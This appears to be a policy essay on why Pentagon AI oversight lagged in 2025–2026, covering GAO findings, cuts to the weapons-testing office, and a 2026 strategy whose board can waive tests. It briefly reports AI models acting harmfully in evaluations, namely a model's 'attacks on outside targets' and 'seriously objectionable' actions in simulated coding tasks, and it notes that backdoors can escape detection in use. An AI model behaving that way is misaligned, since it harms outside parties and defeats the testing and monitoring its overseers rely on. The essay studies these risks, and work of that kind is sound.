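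The armed services and defence agencies are supposed to solve shared problems at the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials from four organisations told GAO that collaboration would have eased problems they had in that period. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to get other organisations' practices. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

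GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the results. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI aims. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks. However, nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and all ten had taken at least one step towards better governance.

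Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share between 12 and 74 per cent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey ended almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it does not cover the portal or the agents staff have built there.

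None of the ten teams had broken a binding rule by ignoring the six aims. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the report.

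### The cuts to the testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently assesses whether the Pentagon's new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any work not required by law and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions, and he expected to save $300 million a year. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the budget cut was almost 80 per cent.

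GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office had recovered to 45 authorised posts by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year, but that left 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with 2.1 before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had less of the secure space needed for classified work.

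Some of the programmes that left the list did not need to stay on it, because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had merged or cancelled them. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not report any case of this happening. The office also rebuilt its cyber team from five posts to nine, one fewer than before the cuts.

The cuts matter for AI mainly because the office lost a team that would have been an obvious choice to help write the test procedures the Pentagon still lacks for generative AI. Defense News reports that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished that team, the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. But the cuts don't explain why GenAI.mil opened without a full assessment, because the office mostly oversees weapon programmes and its testing manual already excluded generative AI.

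### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. Each project has a single accountable leader, reports progress monthly and was due to give its first demonstration within six months.

The memo requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. It also makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't keep up may lose the contract. Hegseth argues that models are improving too quickly for the department to work with ones that are months or years old.

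A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The memo lists authorisations to operate, test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the things that may block progress. The board could therefore waive, for example, the rule in the Pentagon's testing manual that makes testers hide some data from developers, but not the assessments that Congress required in the 2026 defence act.

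WashingtonExec (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, who points out that the memo does not mention compensating controls (substitute safeguards) for these waivers. For example, a board that let an agent skip a month of testing could restrict it to reading files during that month.

The memo also directs the CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions. Leaders will base future funding mainly on these measures, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. "Mission impact" could include accuracy, but the memo does not require anyone to count wrong outputs, failed tests or errors that reviewers missed. An office that delays an agent to fix its citations will score worse on deployment speed and may get no credit for the better citations.

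Hegseth justifies all this on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment. AI researchers would take "imperfect alignment" to mean that models pursue the wrong aims. It could also mean that offices have not yet agreed with each other, since Hegseth complained in a speech that month about slow "staffing and committee cycles". Depending on the reading, the Pentagon knowingly accepts either some misalignment in its models or the deployment of AI before every office has approved it. Both readings favour deploying AI when a check is unfinished.

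In the same speech, Hegseth redefined Responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The new definition leaves out monitoring and the ability to switch a system off. In October, GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department applies its 2020 ethical principles, which include both. A project team could reasonably be unsure which definition to follow.

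Until August 2025, the head of the CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian. The office now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also runs the Barrier Removal Board. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has made AI more prominent and let the office work much faster. But the Responsible AI Division now answers to the same official who has to speed up adoption and whose board can waive the checks.

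### Which explanations fit the record?

Much of the lag since 2025 results from deliberate choices. The testing office had experienced staff, but Hegseth chose to cut their posts. The January strategy lists testing among the barriers to remove. But these choices can't explain how the lag started. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office. That November, the Pentagon's inspector general found the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy overdue (DoD OIG, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024). GAO also finished its survey almost five months before the strategy appeared.

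Scarce skills are also a problem. In 2023 GAO asked the Pentagon for a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. The department said it would need more money to finish, and GAO's request was still open in September 2025. The department will struggle to assign AI specialists to testing if it can't identify them.

However, the Pentagon caused part of this shortage itself. It shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 with little analysis of the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). By June 2026 it was recruiting technologists for two-year terms to help put AI into use, as Tucker reported in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026). The Responsible AI Division needed only seven more people, and officials cited restructuring, rather than a lack of candidates, as the reason for leaving the posts empty.

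The 2022 plan divides authority over Responsible AI. The CDAO writes guidance, and each service or agency has to carry it out and find the staff. GAO had already made recommendations on how the department's organisations should collaborate on AI, and these were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon can put one person in charge, as it did with each pace-setting project, but it did not do so for assurance. Divided authority helps to explain why the work stalled when the council stopped meeting, but not why leaders left the arrangement as it was.

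Secrecy explains less of the lag. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the testing office's loss of secure workspace will have slowed some reviews. But GenAI.mil is unclassified, and it has far more users than any classified AI system the Pentagon has described. Secrecy has more effect on what outsiders can know. For example, CDAO officials told GAO that the true number of AI projects was probably higher than the 378 they had counted.

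The Pentagon has no test manual for generative AI, and nobody can yet demand proof that a model has no backdoor, because testing methods are immature. Suppliers add to the difficulty. The Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about data and algorithms. But the Pentagon doesn't need new science to write a charter, fill a post or decide who will monitor a system.

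New models also arrive faster than officials can write rules. Civilian agencies' use of generative AI rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024, and GAO found that agencies had trouble following federal policy while the technology kept changing. Pentagon officials said the council lapsed partly because they were working on a toolkit for generative AI. The pace of change explains the 29 unfinished tasks less well, because the department set those in 2022, before ChatGPT's success made generative AI urgent.

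In Britain, JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to name a responsible senior officer, which suggests that a defence ministry can decide who is accountable even when methods are immature and releases are rapid. This is only a partial comparison, because the directive doesn't show whether staff comply with it.

Governance has also lagged in British civilian departments, which have no board that waives tests. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data jobs in the previous year's civil service recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled. It also found that departments had published only 33 records of their algorithmic tools by January 2025, despite a requirement to publish them. These findings suggest that skills shortages and weak enforcement can cause a lag on their own, although ministers were also pressing for faster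 adoption.

The Pentagon's lag began before the January strategy, so the strategy cannot be its original cause. Secrecy and immature methods are not enough to explain the lag either, because there are basic gaps on unclassified systems. Scarce skills and low priority are harder to separate, since a leader who values oversight less will recruit fewer people for it, and an understaffed office will miss meetings whatever its leader thinks. The cut to the testing office is the clearest evidence of choice, because that office already had skilled staff.

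### The case for speed

Troops still have to fight while they wait for a useful tool, and a rival may already have it. A safety review does not record these harms. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department should accept more failed or flawed purchases so that troops are less likely to lose because they lack equipment. The impatience extends beyond this administration. Richard Danzig, President Clinton's Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Pentagon has had its wake-up call about AI and now needs "to get out of bed".

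Delay can also leave staff with a less safe model. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra did something seriously objectionable about half as often as its predecessor. If a department's agents did a million such tasks a month, keeping the older model while reviewing Astra would lead to about 720 more serious cases each month than switching to Astra. Newer models also resist hidden instructions better.

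The strategy's other argument is that people learn faster from using a system than from reviewing it. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback "within days not years" and send out corrections quickly. The arithmetic supports this for some faults. A review with 3,000 random tests has a 3 per cent chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. If GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users each made one request a day, they would encounter it about five times a day. Even if they reported only one case in ten, there would be a 97 per cent chance of at least one report within a week. Users also try things that no reviewer would have thought to test.

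Whether a review is worth its delay depends on five quantities. Let *b* be the benefit of the tool per month, *m* the length of the review in months, *p* the chance that the tool has a serious fault, *c* the chance that the review would catch it, and *h* the harm it would otherwise do. Waiting is worthwhile only if

*p* × *c* × *h* > *m* × *b*.

If a one-month review has a 50 per cent chance of catching a fault that is present in 5 per cent of tools, waiting makes sense only if the fault would do more harm than the tool does good in 40 months. Few mistakes in a tool that fills in travel forms, one of the uses Vincent describes for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, would do that much harm.

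### What the case for speed leaves out

The same inequality can favour waiting when the stakes are higher. One of the pace-setting projects, Agent Network, is developing agents for work that ranges from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A fault there could kill people, which no later update could undo, so *h* could easily be far more than 40 months of benefit. Hegseth's memo applies a single judgement about risk to both travel forms and strikes. It also gives no estimate of how much is lost by waiting, so a reader can't check the judgement for either.

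Use reveals faults only if users can see and report them. A reader usually has no reason to suspect that a summary has omitted a vital paragraph. If the fault in the earlier example occurs five times a day but readers notice only one in 10,000 occurrences, the first report would take more than five years on average. A backdoor might never appear in ordinary use. Learning from use therefore depends on logs, sampling and incident reports, but the strategy did not create a department-wide way to report incidents.

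Newer models are also not safer in every respect, as Astra's attacks on outside targets in AISI's exercises showed. This is a reason to test each new model rather than keep the old one for two years. An office with a saved set of past cases could run a useful check of a new model on them well within the Pentagon's 30-day target.

Several critics argue that assurance speeds adoption. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. The Pentagon used to make this argument too. Its 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by overcoming hesitancy. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* likewise calls it a misconception that safety and performance are at odds.

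The West Point experiment gives this some support, because cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser had been through extensive testing. But they were responding to a description of the testing, so an unfounded claim might work equally well until the first serious failure. GenAI.mil also reached 1.7 million users without the assurance these critics want. People will evidently try an AI tool before anyone has assured it, but the user totals don't show whether they will rely on it for important work.

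There is better evidence that removing checks doesn't by itself speed up adoption. In January Hegseth promised that Grok would join GenAI.mil that month, but it arrived on 31 August. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting projects and has said nothing about their progress. They agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but object that the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight without a matching increase in people to evaluate the models. The President's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not assign it to an office or direct any money to it.

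The Barrier Removal Board has the same problem. It can sensibly waive a test only if it understands what the test might have found, which takes people who know how to test. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law paper from George Washington University, argues that the strategy relies on officials' discretion while retirements, buyouts and job cuts remove the procurement staff who would exercise it. With fewer experts to advise it, the board is more likely to waive tests that protect commanders along with pointless forms.
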